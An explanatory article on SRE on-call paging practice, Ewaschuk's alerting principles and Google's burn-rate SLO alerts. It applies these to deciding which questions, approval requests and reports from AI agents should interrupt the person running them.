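# On-call paging and alerting practice, and what it offers for routing questions and reports from AI agents

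## How on-call work is organised, and why agents raise a similar problem

Search engines, online shops and email services run day and night, and parts of them fail at all hours. Companies therefore keep a named engineer on call at all times to respond if monitoring software detects a serious fault. Much of the written guidance on this work comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google. Ben Treynor Sloss, who took charge of a production team of seven engineers there in 2003, described SRE in the *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". Site reliability engineers keep services running and write software that reduces the need for manual repairs.

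People who run AI agents face a related problem. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no supervision between them. A coding agent, for instance, may find a bug, change the code and run the tests on its own. Someone running several agents receives questions, requests for permission and progress reports, and has to decide which are worth an interruption. Operations teams have faced the same decision about messages from monitoring software for two decades.

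### Who is on call

The *on-call engineer* is the person who must respond to urgent messages during a set shift. A rotation is the schedule by which team members take turns. In a team of eight with week-long shifts and two people on call at a time, each engineer serves one week in four. The primary engineer takes urgent messages first. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, the secondary picks up what the primary misses on some teams and handles less urgent production work on others. Some teams spread the rotation over sites in distant time zones so that nobody has to work at night.

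How fast the engineer must respond depends on how reliable the service has to be. Google typically allows 5 minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less time-sensitive ones. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so taking 30 minutes to respond to a single outage would miss the target.

Engineers train before they join an on-call rotation. Google's *On-Call* describes a new team in Mountain View that spent its first months role-playing past incidents and shadowing the engineers it was to replace, then took over with the old team as backup. The new team also updated the playbooks, which are short guides to what each automated alert means and which repairs to try. At the end of a shift, the outgoing engineer sends the next one a handoff email.

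### The path of an alert

Suppose a software update at an online shop breaks the link between the checkout page and its database at 02:10, and one checkout request in ten starts to fail. The failed checkouts are the *symptom*, the harm that users notice, and the broken link is the *cause*, the internal fault that produces it. Which label applies can depend on the team. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* points out that slow database reads are a symptom to the database team and a cause to the team that runs the website.

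Monitoring software counts requests and errors and checks the counts against rules that engineers wrote. Under one of the shop's rules, the software produces an *alert*, a message meant to reach a person by any channel, if more than 2% of checkout requests fail over five minutes. This alert is sent as a *page*, which urgently seeks the attention of a specific person, and the on-call engineer's phone rings. A less urgent fault produces a *ticket*, a tracked work item for a problem that needs attention soon but not immediately. Google's example is a failing database backup for a service that has not launched yet. (O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* uses "alert" only for messages that need immediate action.) Google has strict tests for which alerts may page anyone.

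The engineer presses a key on the phone. This *acknowledgement* signals that a responder has taken the page and stops the system from trying other people, though the checkout is still broken. Without it, the system would continue through the *escalation policy*, the written order of people and channels to try, with a time limit for each. The shop's policy is to phone the primary first, then try the secondary after five minutes and the head of engineering after fifteen.

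The engineer then does triage, which means working out how bad the fault is and whom it affects. Many teams label the amount of harm with a *severity level* and use it to decide the response. The shop counts failed payments as severity 1 and a misplaced logo as severity 3. The engineer next reverses the update to limit the damage to customers, and leaves the search for the underlying mistake until afterwards. The whole disruption is one *incident*, even if separate rules for checkout, payments and order emails each caused a page.

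The last step is a review, in which the engineers write a postmortem that records what happened and when, why it happened, and what would keep it from happening again. Google wants postmortems to focus on events and not blame individuals. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. Google's reliability engineers got a page, worked with the product's developers to limit the outage, and wrote a postmortem once the service was back to normal.

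AI systems have recently become part of this path. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a Google system that intercepts an alert before any person sees it, spends about two minutes collecting recent changes, logs and similar past incidents, and attaches what it finds to the alert. A second system, AI Operator, investigates the alert as first responder and chooses a repair. It carries out repairs for minor incidents on its own, but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. When it cannot identify the cause, it escalates to a person and posts its investigation so far. Some people on call at Google therefore already receive requests from an agent.

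### Targets, budgets and load

Whether a fault justifies a phone call at night depends on how much failure is acceptable for the service. A *service level objective* (SLO) is a target for how often a service must work, such as completing 99.9% of the shop's checkout requests over 30 days. The *error budget* is the amount of failure that the target allows. If the shop handles a million checkout requests in 30 days, the budget is 1,000 failed requests.

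The *burn rate* is how fast failures are using up that budget:

burn rate = observed share of failures ÷ share of failures that the SLO allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts the full 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three. The broken checkout fails 10% of requests against an allowance of 0.1%, so its burn rate is 100. With steady traffic, it would use up the month's budget in a little over seven hours, before most of the staff had started work.

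A fault like this one can also trigger the same rule repeatedly, along with several neighbouring rules. *Deduplication* drops repeats of the same alert, so forty identical checkout alerts become one. *Grouping* sends related alerts, here the ones for checkout, payments and order emails, as a single message. Both interrupt the engineer less during the incident.

*Pager load* is the number of paging incidents an on-call engineer receives in a shift. Three pages about the broken checkout count as one, because they belong to the same incident. Google limits pager load to protect its engineers' health, and because people who receive too many pages start to skim them and may ignore a real one.

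### What agents send to people

An agent sends people three kinds of message. It asks a *question* when it lacks information, such as which currency a report should use. In an *approval request*, it asks permission for something it intends to do, such as sending an email to a customer. A *report* only gives information, for example that the agent's tests have passed, and needs no reply. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025), an article from the software company LangChain, makes nearly the same distinctions but calls the three kinds question, review and notify. Chase's email assistant might ask whether its user wants to attend a conference, submit a drafted reply for review, or point out a document that needs a signature the assistant cannot give.

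Whether the agent waits for an answer matters most for the person's time. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a language model controls a robot by calling software tools. Two of the tools contact a person. The query_user tool sends a question, such as which of two similar-looking objects the user meant or whether the robot may touch something personal, and waits for the answer. The notify_user tool sends a message and lets the robot carry on, for instance when a long action is starting. The model makes only one tool call at a time, so an unanswered query_user holds up the whole task. The robot is meant to ask only as a last resort, after checking its own record of the scene, and Thea stores settled answers so that the same question does not come up twice.

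Thea sends questions and approval requests through the same tool because both wait for a reply. But a person who answers a question supplies a fact or a preference, while a person who approves an action takes some responsibility for its consequences. Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, has separate states for these two kinds of paused work. Google Cloud's documentation lists them as "input required", for missing information, and "auth required", for missing authorization. The protocol also has a separate state for finished work.

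It is not always clear whether an agent needs information or permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) uses "auth required" both for an agent that lacks an access token and for one whose next step is destructive and needs a person's consent. Only the second requires someone to judge whether the step is wise. An expired credential is closer to a question, because the agent lacks something a person can supply, although it needs a renewal rather than a fact. When one agent is working for another, a pause in its task can also halt the other agent's task, and a whole chain of tasks can end up waiting for one person.

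### How many people run several agents at once

One agent with one question doesn't create a routing problem. The best figures on how often people run several agents at once come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest number of agents each user had running at once in the week before June 11, 2026. It counted two agents as simultaneous if they worked in different threads and overlapped by at least 30 seconds.

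Most customers never ran two agents at once (63.9% of users on personal plans and 67.4% on business plans), and most of the rest never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time all week, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. Across the users studied, more than 10% managed three or more at once at some point each week.

These figures cover one company's product, and most of the researchers work for that company. They say that OpenAI is not typical, since its staff know the tools well and face no limits on use. The 30-second threshold is also low enough to include brief overlaps that needed nobody's attention. Most importantly, the measure counts agents at work, not messages that needed a reply, so it shows how many agents could interrupt a person but not how often they do. The shares may have risen since June, as the number of active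 Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

### An invented night with twelve agents

In an invented case, Ines, an engineer at the online shop, starts twelve coding agents at 22:00 and goes to bed. She plans to look at their work at 07:00. During the night six messages arrive, three of them about the same credential.

| Time | Message | Kind | If Ines replies only at 07:00 |
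|---|---|---|---|
| 23:40 | Agent 3 is building an order export and does not know whether to show dates in the customer's time zone or the shop's | Question | The agent can pick one and continue, at the risk of some rework |
| 01:15 | Agent 7 wants to delete a database table of old customer records that appears to be unused | Approval request | The table stays and the clean-up waits |
| 02:30 | Agents 4, 9 and 11 each find that a shared credential for the test servers has expired | Question (three messages) | Three agents stand idle for four and a half hours |
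| 04:50 | Agent 2 has finished its task and the tests pass | Report | Nothing is lost |

None of these messages concerns a customer having trouble at that moment, so by on-call standards none of them should wake Ines. But she loses 13.5 hours of agent work because of the credential, which she could have renewed in two minutes.

### Where the two settings differ

Monitoring alerts come from fixed rules, while agents compose their own messages. Engineers at Google keep paging rules simple enough for everyone on the team to understand, and they avoid systems that try to learn their own thresholds. A fixed rule produces the same alert every time the same condition occurs, and engineers can permanently correct one that raises false alarms. Three agents, however, may describe the same expired credential in three different ways, and one of them may call it critical. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* holds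 that software should do all the interpreting and that people should be notified only when they need to act, but a free-text message leaves some of the interpreting to the person. An agent can also explain what it has already tried and answer a follow-up question, which a threshold on an error count cannot do.

A page also generally means that users are being harmed, while an agent's question often means only that information is missing. The shop can measure the harm from its broken checkout because it has an SLO, and each minute of delay adds failed payments. Ines has no such target for her agents. Delay leaves an agent idle in one case and may lead to a wrong guess in another. An outage gets worse while nobody responds, but the customer records in the deletion request are safe while Ines sleeps. The risk there is that someone half awake will approve the deletion too hastily.

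The two cases also differ in who can answer. A team shares a pager, so a missed page passes to the secondary, and training and playbooks prepare any member of the rotation to deal with it. An agent's owner often has no such backup. A colleague with the right access could renew the credential for Ines, but no colleague knows which time zone she wants in the export, so an escalation policy that woke one at 23:45 would not get that question answered.

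## Google's rules for what may page a person

Most of Google's published rules on paging originated with one engineer, Rob Ewaschuk. After seven years on call for services of many sizes, he wrote *My Philosophy on Alerting*, which explains how he decided whether a new monitoring rule should page anyone. The essay grew into the chapter "Monitoring Distributed Systems" in Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). A few months later, Google reissued the chapter as a 20-page report by Ewaschuk and Betsy Beyer, one of the book's editors. The makers of Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, still recommend the essay to their users in *Alerting*.

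The essay is undated, and later writers disagree about the year. Backend Engineering Essentials' *Alerting Philosophy* gives 2012 without a source, while a bookmark on jmason.ie (2025) gives 2014. A note at the top of the essay links to a mid-2014 discussion on the forum Hacker News, so the text was public by then. The evidence supports 2014, though Ewaschuk may have drafted the essay earlier.

### The tests for a page

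Ewaschuk wants every page to be urgent, important, actionable and real, and to require intelligence. He found he could react with urgency only a few times a day before tiring. He doesn't define "important" separately, but ties it to problems that users notice or soon will. A page is actionable if the engineer has something to do beyond noting that the same page has come again. If fixed steps are enough, a script should follow them instead.

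To apply these tests, he asks five questions about any new rule that might page someone:

- Does it detect an urgent condition that no other rule detects, that someone can act on, and that users notice or soon will?
- Will the engineer ever be able to ignore it as harmless, and could a better rule leave those cases out?
- Does it definitely mean harm to users, or could test traffic set it off?
- Can the engineer do something about it, and does that have to happen now or could it wait until morning?
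- Is someone else getting a page for the same problem?

The online shop's checkout rule does well on the first question, but applying the others might still improve it. If the shop's developers place fake orders at night to test the payment system, the rule should exclude them. If the database team also gets paged for the broken link, the shop could delay its own page by a few minutes to give that team time to fix the link.

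In the 2016 chapter, Google added the questions of whether software could safely take the action instead and whether the action is a lasting fix or a workaround. The chapter also adds a test that a page should concern a novel problem. This test makes more sense as a demand on the team after the first page. Google wants engineers to remove the cause of a recurring problem or, if they can't, to automate the response fully. Read literally, the test would rule out a page when the checkout breaks the same way a second time, which can't be right if customers are unable to pay.

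The rule that pages should involve new problems and require intelligence seems at odds with Google's use of playbooks, which tell engineers how to respond to known alerts. Ewaschuk's answer is to keep playbooks short. The best he has seen contain a few notes on what the alert means and what is currently worth watching for. When a playbook has a long flow chart, he suspects the team is describing faults when it could be fixing them.

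Early Gmail shows why teams keep pages that need only a rote response. Gmail ran on Workqueue, which Google had built for batch jobs on its search index. An alert fired whenever Workqueue stopped running one of Gmail's many thousands of tasks, each of which served a fraction of a percent of users. The engineers couldn't easily fix the bugs, so they built a tool that nudged the scheduler to limit the effect on users. They then argued over whether to automate the whole response, because some feared that an automated workaround would delay the real fix. Google considers that fear credible, but still treats pages with rote responses as a warning sign. In its view, a team that refuses to automate them doubts that it will ever fix the underlying problems.

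### How accurate a rule has to be

Ewaschuk considers a rule broken if less than half of its alerts are accurate, and thinks that even 10% false positives merit attention. Suppose the checkout rule sends 20 pages in three months, and the engineer finds nothing wrong in 11 cases. Its accuracy is 45%, so the team should remove the rule, send its alerts through a less urgent channel or collect the data another way. The team will only notice the problem if it keeps a record of its pages. Ewaschuk suggests a weekly review and quarterly statistics, because patterns get lost as the pager passes between people.

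These percentages are rules of thumb from one engineer's experience, and they measure only false alarms. An alerting rule that fires correctly once a year and misses four outages would score 100%. Ewaschuk leans towards fewer alerts because he thinks too much monitoring is harder to correct than too little.

Google's experience with Bigtable, its internal database service, supports him. The team had set its target on the average speed of requests, and the slowest 5% were often so slow that they dominated the average. Engineers got emails as the average approached the target and pages when it missed the target. They spent so long sorting through these alerts that they often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily based the target on the 75th percentile, the time within which three quarters of requests finish, so the slowest requests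 no longer counted. That gave the engineers time to fix the faults in Bigtable and the storage software beneath it.

### Why symptoms make better pages than causes

Customers of the shop care whether they can pay, not whether a database server is down. Ewaschuk would page on the failed payments and leave the server out of the paging rules, for three reasons.

The engineers need a rule that detects the symptom anyway, because a network fault, an overloaded processor or something nobody has thought of can also break the checkout. With that rule in place, they learn nothing new from a page about the server, and they have two rules to tune instead of one. The server can also go down without harming anyone, for instance while engineers are replacing it, or because requests now switch to another server automatically. Engineers could write an exception for each case, but the rules would grow more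 complicated and customers would be no better off.

Some outages have no broken part for a cause-based rule to detect. Beyer and colleagues discuss the Google Maps failure in Japan in a chapter on major outages where no single component fails.

Ewaschuk advises measuring symptoms close to the user. For many services that means the load balancer, which spreads incoming requests across the servers. Measurements there leave out errors that a retry has fixed, but they do catch a server that drops connections without recording an error. The user's browser is closer still, but measurements from it also reflect bad home connections and slow laptops, so he would hesitate to page on them.

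These rules can produce few pages even during a serious outage. *Alerting for Distributed Systems* (Rabenstein, 2016) describes a day when SoundCloud, a music service with roughly a hundred engineers, was down and only one page fired. The postmortem included a complaint that such a bad outage should have caused more pages. By Ewaschuk's standard, one was enough because it got an engineer working on the problem.

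Causes become useful once the engineer is awake. Ewaschuk suggests that every page should list, beneath the symptom, any cause-based rules that are also firing. His sample page has these lines:

| Line on the page | What it tells the engineer |
|---|---|
| TooMany500StatusCodes | Symptom: 10.7% of responses over three minutes were server errors |
| JanitorProcessNotKeepingUp | Possible cause: a clean-up process has fallen behind |
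| UserDatabaseShardDown | Possible cause: one section of the user database is down |
| FreshnessIndexBehind | Possible cause: an index is out of date |

The database is the most likely cause here. If the symptom had been stale search results, the engineer would have checked the index first. A badly tuned rule for detecting causes now adds one line for the engineer to read, where before it led to a phone call and an investigation. Before adding a cause to the list, engineers should check that another rule detects its symptom.

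Ewaschuk would drop even this list if a team's dashboards let engineers get from symptom to cause quickly enough. *Love (and Alerting) in the Time of Cholera (and Observability)*, on charity.wtf, goes further and calls such paging alerts a crutch that engineers can stop using once their tools let them trace any error to its source.

### When a cause may page

Ewaschuk allows several exceptions. One is for failures with no early symptom, such as when a service works normally until its storage is full. He would page if usage is above 80% and, at the last hour's rate of growth, the space will run out within four hours. A less urgent rule, which opens a ticket when usage is above 90% and the space will run out within four days, should catch most cases earlier. Rabenstein prefers rules like these to a fixed limit of, say, 85%, which would alert on a disk that has been stable at 86% for months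 but not on an emptier one that is filling up fast.

A fault can also be too small to stand out. If a service completes 99.99% of requests, a recurring event that breaks 0.001% of them accounts for only a tenth of the usual failures. No rule based on the overall failure rate will reliably catch it, so engineers may have to alert on the event itself.

Ewaschuk's last main exception is for cases where measuring at the top of the system loses detail. Customers tolerate a slow credit card check more readily than a slow product page, but the load balancer may not distinguish between the two. He would then measure further down, at the highest point where the difference is still visible. The Prometheus guidance also has an exception for severe failures that users never notice, such as one that is losing the company a lot of money.

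Davidovič and Beyer (2019), in *Reduce toil through better alerting*, object to the division into symptoms and causes itself. They argue that it makes engineers worry about which side of the line an alert falls on, when they should be asking whether the alert helps to run the service. They sort alerts by how close the danger is:

| Kind of alert | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Business goals are in immediate danger | The service is about to miss its SLO |
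| Proactive | Trouble is likely soon | Storage will be full in a week |
| Investigative | Something is unusual and may or may not matter | A program keeps restarting, but spare copies hide it from users |

A team should get its reactive alerts right before it adds proactive ones, and add investigative ones last. If the alerts become too much to handle, it should switch off the investigative ones first, then the proactive ones, and restore them only after a month or so of calm. If more than one or two of its last ten postmortems concern problems that the SLO alerts missed, it should correct its measurements or its definition of an outage before writing more proactive or investigative alerts.

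In practice the two positions are close. Davidovič and Beyer also start from alerts on symptoms, and Ewaschuk's storage rules are in effect proactive alerts. They differ mainly over the restarting program. Ewaschuk would show it on a dashboard or in the list beneath a page, while Davidovič and Beyer would let it trigger its own alert, perhaps only during business hours. Google seems to accept the correction, since it lists their article among the updates to the alerting chapter on its *Site Reliability Engineering* website.

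### Tickets and daily reports

Ewaschuk uses "sub-critical" for alerts that can wait a little while, and thinks an on-call rotation can't be quiet without a system for handling them. The monitoring software can open a ticket for each problem, as long as repeats of the same alert go into the same ticket. It can also send a daily report of every sub-critical alert that is currently firing, such as one for a database more than 90% full or for more than 1,000 very slow requests in the past day.

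Tickets and daily reports both fail if nobody has to deal with them. A ticket about a filling disk is useless if nobody reads it until the disk is full, and so is a daily report that nobody is assigned to read. Ewaschuk wants the on-call engineer or another named person to review the report every day or at every shift change. The team also has to be honest about how long this takes, or it will fall further behind. Davidovič and Beyer describe teams that declare "ticket bankruptcy", closing a large batch of tickets at once to start over.

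Mailing lists and chat channels are worse, in Ewaschuk's experience, because people soon set up a separate list or channel for alerts and stop reading it. He would use them only for a few days or weeks, to check that a new rule doesn't fire too often. Google's 2016 chapter recommends a dashboard that shows all current sub-critical problems, which avoids full inboxes but still requires somebody to look at it.

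### What the 2026 edition changes

Google announced a completely rewritten edition of its book in October 2026. In *SRE book second edition*, Beyer and Huska (2026) point to ten years of change in how companies build and run software, including the spread of AI. ＠IT's *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂 “システム運用の常識”はどう変わった？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, lists what Google thinks has changed in practice since 2016.

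Two of the changes concern alerts. Engineers used to track basic availability and manage error budgets by hand. They now set several layers of SLOs from the user's point of view and base alerts on the burn rate. They also used to investigate alerts by hand with static dashboards and logs, but now they use distributed tracing, which follows a request through all the programs that handle it, and software that looks for connections between anomalies.

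That software helps an engineer find the cause of a known fault and doesn't decide whether to wake someone, so it need not conflict with Google's 2016 practice of avoiding "magic" systems that claim to detect causes automatically. Rabenstein made the same distinction in 2016, accepting complex anomaly detection for some purposes but not for pages. ＠IT mentions no change to the tests for a page, and reports that Google considers the basic principles of SRE unchanged. The first of the two changes takes Ewaschuk's argument further, since an SLO set from the user's point of view measures symptoms.

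### Sorting the agents' messages

None of the six messages that Ines's agents sent overnight passes all of Ewaschuk's tests.

| Message | Test it fails | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 asks which time zone to use in the export | Urgent: the agent can choose one and continue | Ticket that records the agent's choice |
| Agent 7 wants to delete a table of old customer records | Urgent: the table is safe while the agent waits | Ticket |
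| Agents 4, 9 and 11 report an expired credential | Needs intelligence: renewal follows fixed steps | Automatic renewal, or one ticket before it expires |
| Agent 2 has finished and its tests pass | Actionable: Ines has nothing to do | Morning report |

The rules are most useful for the credential. Like storage, it causes no trouble until it runs out, but its expiry date is known in advance. A check at 22:00 for credentials due to expire before 07:00 would have produced one ticket while Ines was still at her desk, and the three agents could have kept working.

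Her 07:00 check of the messages serves as the daily report, and it has the same weakness. If she starts her agents on a Friday evening and nobody reads their questions until Monday, filing those questions as tickets is no better than sending them to a neglected mailing list.

### What counts as a symptom for an agent

Ewaschuk starts from what users care about, and an agent's user is its owner. A symptom is then harm to the outcome the owner wants. A failed tool call is a cause, and it may not lead to that harm because the agent may try again or find another way. Paging Ines for every failed call would repeat the early Gmail team's mistake of sending an alert for each stopped task.

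Whether an idle agent is a symptom depends on what Ines needs. Three idle agents put the work at risk if she has promised it for 09:00, but do little harm if she needs it next week. She would have to tell the system in advance which results matter and when she needs them, much as the shop does for its checkout with an SLO.

Agent 2's report that its tests pass is also a measurement from inside the system. Using the finished program as a customer would is closer to Ewaschuk's advice, but not every outcome can be checked that way. If Agent 3 picks the wrong time zone, the export runs without an error, and the harm appears only when someone in accounts enters an order under the wrong date. Ines has to see the time zone question itself rather than rely on an alert, because a monitoring rule can't determine which answer she wanted.

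### Actions that nobody can undo

Symptom-based alerting relies on having time to limit the damage after a symptom appears. The shop can reverse its faulty update and take payments again. But if Agent 7 deletes customer records that turn out to matter and have no backup, the first symptom will appear too late to recover them. Ordinary services have this problem too. Google's 2016 list of symptoms includes private content that anyone can read, and a stranger may have copied it before the alert goes out.

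Ewaschuk's exception for failures without early symptoms only partly helps. His storage rule works because usage grows at a measurable rate, but a deletion happens in one step. The system has to catch the deletion before it happens, so it needs a rule that alerts on a cause. Davidovič and Beyer's definition of an alert allows this, since it includes cases where software could act by itself but would be too dangerous to leave unsupervised.

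A disk keeps filling while a storage alert waits for an answer, but a deletion can be held until someone responds, so an agent's request for approval can be a ticket instead of a page. The hold should come from a fixed rule, such as one that blocks every deletion of a customer table without approval. If the agent had to decide which actions were dangerous, it might never ask about a table it wrongly believed to be unused.

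A page makes sense when waiting also does harm. Suppose Agent 7 discovers at 01:15 that the shop's secret payment key is on a public website. It wants to revoke the key, but that would stop all payments until someone installs a new one. Thieves could use the key while the agent waits for an answer, so its request passes all of Ewaschuk's tests.

The accuracy standard can't be applied unchanged to approval requests. If Ines approves nine deletions out of ten, those nine requests weren't necessarily false alarms. Refusing the tenth may have saved the customer records, and nobody could have known beforehand which request that would be. Davidovič and Beyer accept that an alert may turn out to be harmless, because software that could tell the difference wouldn't have needed to involve a person. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of whether agents' requests are worth sending.

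### What "needs intelligence" means once agents can respond

In 2016, Google's test that a page must require intelligence separated work for people from work for scripts. Agents now do much of the work that the test left to people. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents help smaller teams find the causes of incidents and repair them faster. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but says it still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence. That weakness may shrink as models improve, so a rule that depends on it would need constant revision.

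Ewaschuk's remarks on playbooks suggest a more durable test. He accepts long instructions when a problem fundamentally requires a human to do something, such as phone a supplier. The equivalent test for an agent's message is whether it would need a person no matter how capable the agent was. Agent 3's message meets this test because only Ines knows which time zone she wants, and Agent 7's does because a person has to be accountable for the loss of the records.

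The expired credential is a harder case. An agent could easily renew it, but the shop may have made it expire so that a person would regularly decide whether the agents should keep their access. If so, automatic renewal would remove that check, and Ines should get the ticket. If the expiry date is a default that nobody chose, software should renew the credential without involving her.

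## Google's error-budget alerts: when a run of failures justifies a page

The online shop can't wake an engineer for every failed payment when its monthly error budget allows 1,000 of them, even though each one harms a customer. It needs a rule that ignores scattered failures but pages an engineer before a run of them uses up much of the budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in its 2018 workbook for reliability engineers, works towards such a rule through six designs. It treats an event as significant if it consumes a large fraction of the error budget.

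### Four measures of an alert rule

- *Precision* is the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event. Ewaschuk's standard, which condemns a rule if fewer than half its alerts are accurate, sets a minimum for precision.
- *Recall* is the share of significant events that produce an alert. A rule that catches one outage in five has a recall of 20%, even if it never raises a false alarm.
- *Detection time* is how long a problem lasts before the alert goes out.
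- *Reset time* is how long the alert keeps firing after someone has fixed the problem. If it is long, engineers may mistake a new outage for the tail of the old one.

Improving one measure often worsens another. A rule that fires at the first failed payment misses nothing but produces many false alarms, while one that waits for more evidence lets an outage do more damage before anyone is paged.

### Three simple rules and their faults

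The most obvious design fires when the recent failure rate reaches the limit set by the target. For a 99.9% target, that means at least 0.1% of requests failed in the past 10 minutes. This alert detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds and has good recall. Its precision is low, because 10 minutes of failures at 0.1% use up only 0.02% of the month's error budget. In the extreme case, engineers could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target.

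Zalando, an online fashion retailer, had this problem, as *Operation-Based SLOs* (Alves, 2022) describes. Its alerts on customer operations, such as placing an order, fired whenever the error rate exceeded the target. Short spikes kept triggering pages, so engineers added conditions on the time of day, the traffic and the length of the spike, largely by trial and error.

Google's second design lengthens the window to 36 hours, which is 5% of a 30-day month. A failure rate that averages 0.1% over that window uses 5% of the month's error budget, so an alert is more likely to matter. The rule still detects a total outage in 2 minutes and 10 seconds. But the failures stay in the average long after the repair, so the alert can keep firing for a day and a half.

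The next design goes back to a short window but alerts only after the error rate has stayed above 0.1% for an hour. This filters out spikes, but the wait is the same however bad the problem is. A total outage uses 140% of the month's budget before the alert fires. A moment of normal service also restarts the wait. In Google's example, which uses a 10-minute wait, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. The alert never fires, even though each spike uses almost 12% of the budget.

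### Setting the threshold by burn rate

The fourth design keeps a one-hour window but raises the threshold. Engineers first decide how much of the budget a problem may use before someone hears of it, then work out the burn rate that would use that much within the window. Two formulas connect the quantities:

budget spent when the alert fires = burn rate × alert window ÷ SLO period

detection time = (1 − SLO) ÷ error rate × alert window × burn rate

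In both formulas, the burn rate is the threshold set in the rule, and the error rate is the share of requests actually failing. A worse outage pushes the window's average over the threshold sooner, so detection time is inversely proportional to the error rate. The formulas assume steady traffic and no earlier failures in the window.

If engineers want an alert when 5% of a 30-day error budget is used in one hour, the threshold is a burn rate of 36, because the month has 720 hours and 0.05 × 720 = 36. With a 99.9% target, the alert fires when more than 3.6% of the past hour's requests have failed. The alert detects a total outage as fast as the 36-hour rule and resets in 58 minutes. Its recall is poor, because a steady burn rate of 35 never triggers it but uses up the month's budget in 20.5 hours.

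Google therefore combines several thresholds in its fifth design. These are its suggested starting values for a 99.9% target over 30 days:

| Budget spent | Window | Calculation | Burn rate | Error rate that triggers it | Sent as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 | 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 | 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

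The one-hour rule now detects that burn rate of 35 in about 25 minutes. Problems that would exhaust the budget within hours or a few days cause a page, and slower ones create a ticket for the next working day. The drawbacks are that there are more numbers to manage and the ticket alert can keep firing for three days. A bad outage also triggers several alerts unless the software suppresses the extra ones.

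### Why a second window stops the alert sooner

Google's final and recommended design pairs each window with another one-twelfth as long: five minutes for the one-hour window, 30 minutes for the six-hour window and six hours for the three-day window. The alert fires only while the average error rate in both windows exceeds the threshold. The long window shows that the problem has used enough of the error budget to matter, and the short window shows that it is still happening.

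The shop's broken checkout starts failing 10% of requests at 02:10. The five-minute average passes 1.44% within a minute and the one-hour average passes it after nearly nine minutes, so the page goes out at about 02:19, with 2% of the budget spent. If the engineer reverses the update at 02:30, the five-minute average drops below the threshold at about 02:34 and the alert stops. The one-hour average stays above the threshold until about 03:21 because its window still includes the earlier failures. An alert based only on that average would keep firing for about 51 minutes after the repair, so the engineer couldn't tell from it that the repair had worked, and a second fault in that time might not cause a new page.

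The shop's existing rule, which fires when more than 2% of requests fail over five minutes, would have paged the engineer at 02:11. It would also page the engineer for a fault that ended on its own just over a minute later, after using about 0.2% of the error budget.

### Targets that are too low or too high

The one-hour rule cannot fire if the target is too low. With a 90% target, a total outage uses 1.4% of the month's budget in an hour, a burn rate of only 10, which is below the rule's threshold of 14.4. Stark, in *Error Budget Is All You Need*, puts the limit at about 93%. With a target slightly above that, only a severe outage triggers the rule. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* describes a test on a small service with a 95% target over 28 days, where 67.2% of requests had to fail for the alert to fire within an hour.

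Very high availability targets leave too little time to page someone. A total outage uses up the monthly error budget of a 99.999% service in 26 seconds, probably before a page can arrive. Google's answer is to release each change to 1% of users first. If a change then fails completely for those users, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

### Low and uneven traffic

Error rates swing widely when a service gets few requests. If a service with a 99.9% target receives ten requests an hour, one failure makes the hourly error rate 10%. That is 100 times the allowed 0.1%, so the burn rate is 100. Google's chapter mistakenly gives it as 1,000, but its own figure for the budget spent, 13.9%, matches a burn rate of 100 for one hour. The rule pages someone immediately, though the request may have failed for a trivial and passing reason. The target allows only seven such failures a month.

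The workbook offers several remedies:

- Software can generate artificial requests, so that a real fault produces enough failures to measure. These requests cover only some of what users do, and their successes can hide failures that real users are having.
- Engineers can monitor related services together, ideally ones that share a likely point of failure such as a database. One small service can then fail completely without much effect on the total.
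- The product can retry failed requests automatically or store them to complete later, so that a single failure does less harm.
- The company can lower the target or lengthen the window. A lower target is a decision about the product, and other plans may depend on the old one.

Grafana, which makes monitoring software, also recommends artificial traffic. Alternatively, it can require a minimum number of failures before any alert, so a service that never has that many failures in a window never triggers one.

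Varying traffic causes a related problem even in busy services. Stark shows that a burn-rate threshold corresponds to the intended share of the budget only if the window contains an average amount of traffic. In sample web traffic, one unusual peak would have delayed the alert until about 27% of the budget was gone, although the rule was meant to fire at 2%.

Stark proposes counting failures instead of calculating a percentage. Two percent of the shop's budget is 20 failures, so the one-hour rule would fire when more than 20 payments fail in an hour, whatever the traffic. On a quiet night with 100 checkout requests an hour, the percentage rule would page someone for two failures. The counting rule would ignore them and still detect a total outage in under 13 minutes. It also works for targets below 93%.

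### How smaller companies have used the method

In *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, Rabenstein describes SoundCloud's version and warns readers that "you are not Google" and that blindly copying Google can go badly wrong. SoundCloud already had a simpler form of error-budget alerting when it adopted Google's windows and burn rates unchanged. These included a fourth pair, a burn rate of 3 over one day, which opens a ticket and appears in the workbook's sample code but not in its table of recommended values. SoundCloud counts failures where outside requests enter its systems, sets a separate target for each service and sends each alert to the team that owns the failing service.

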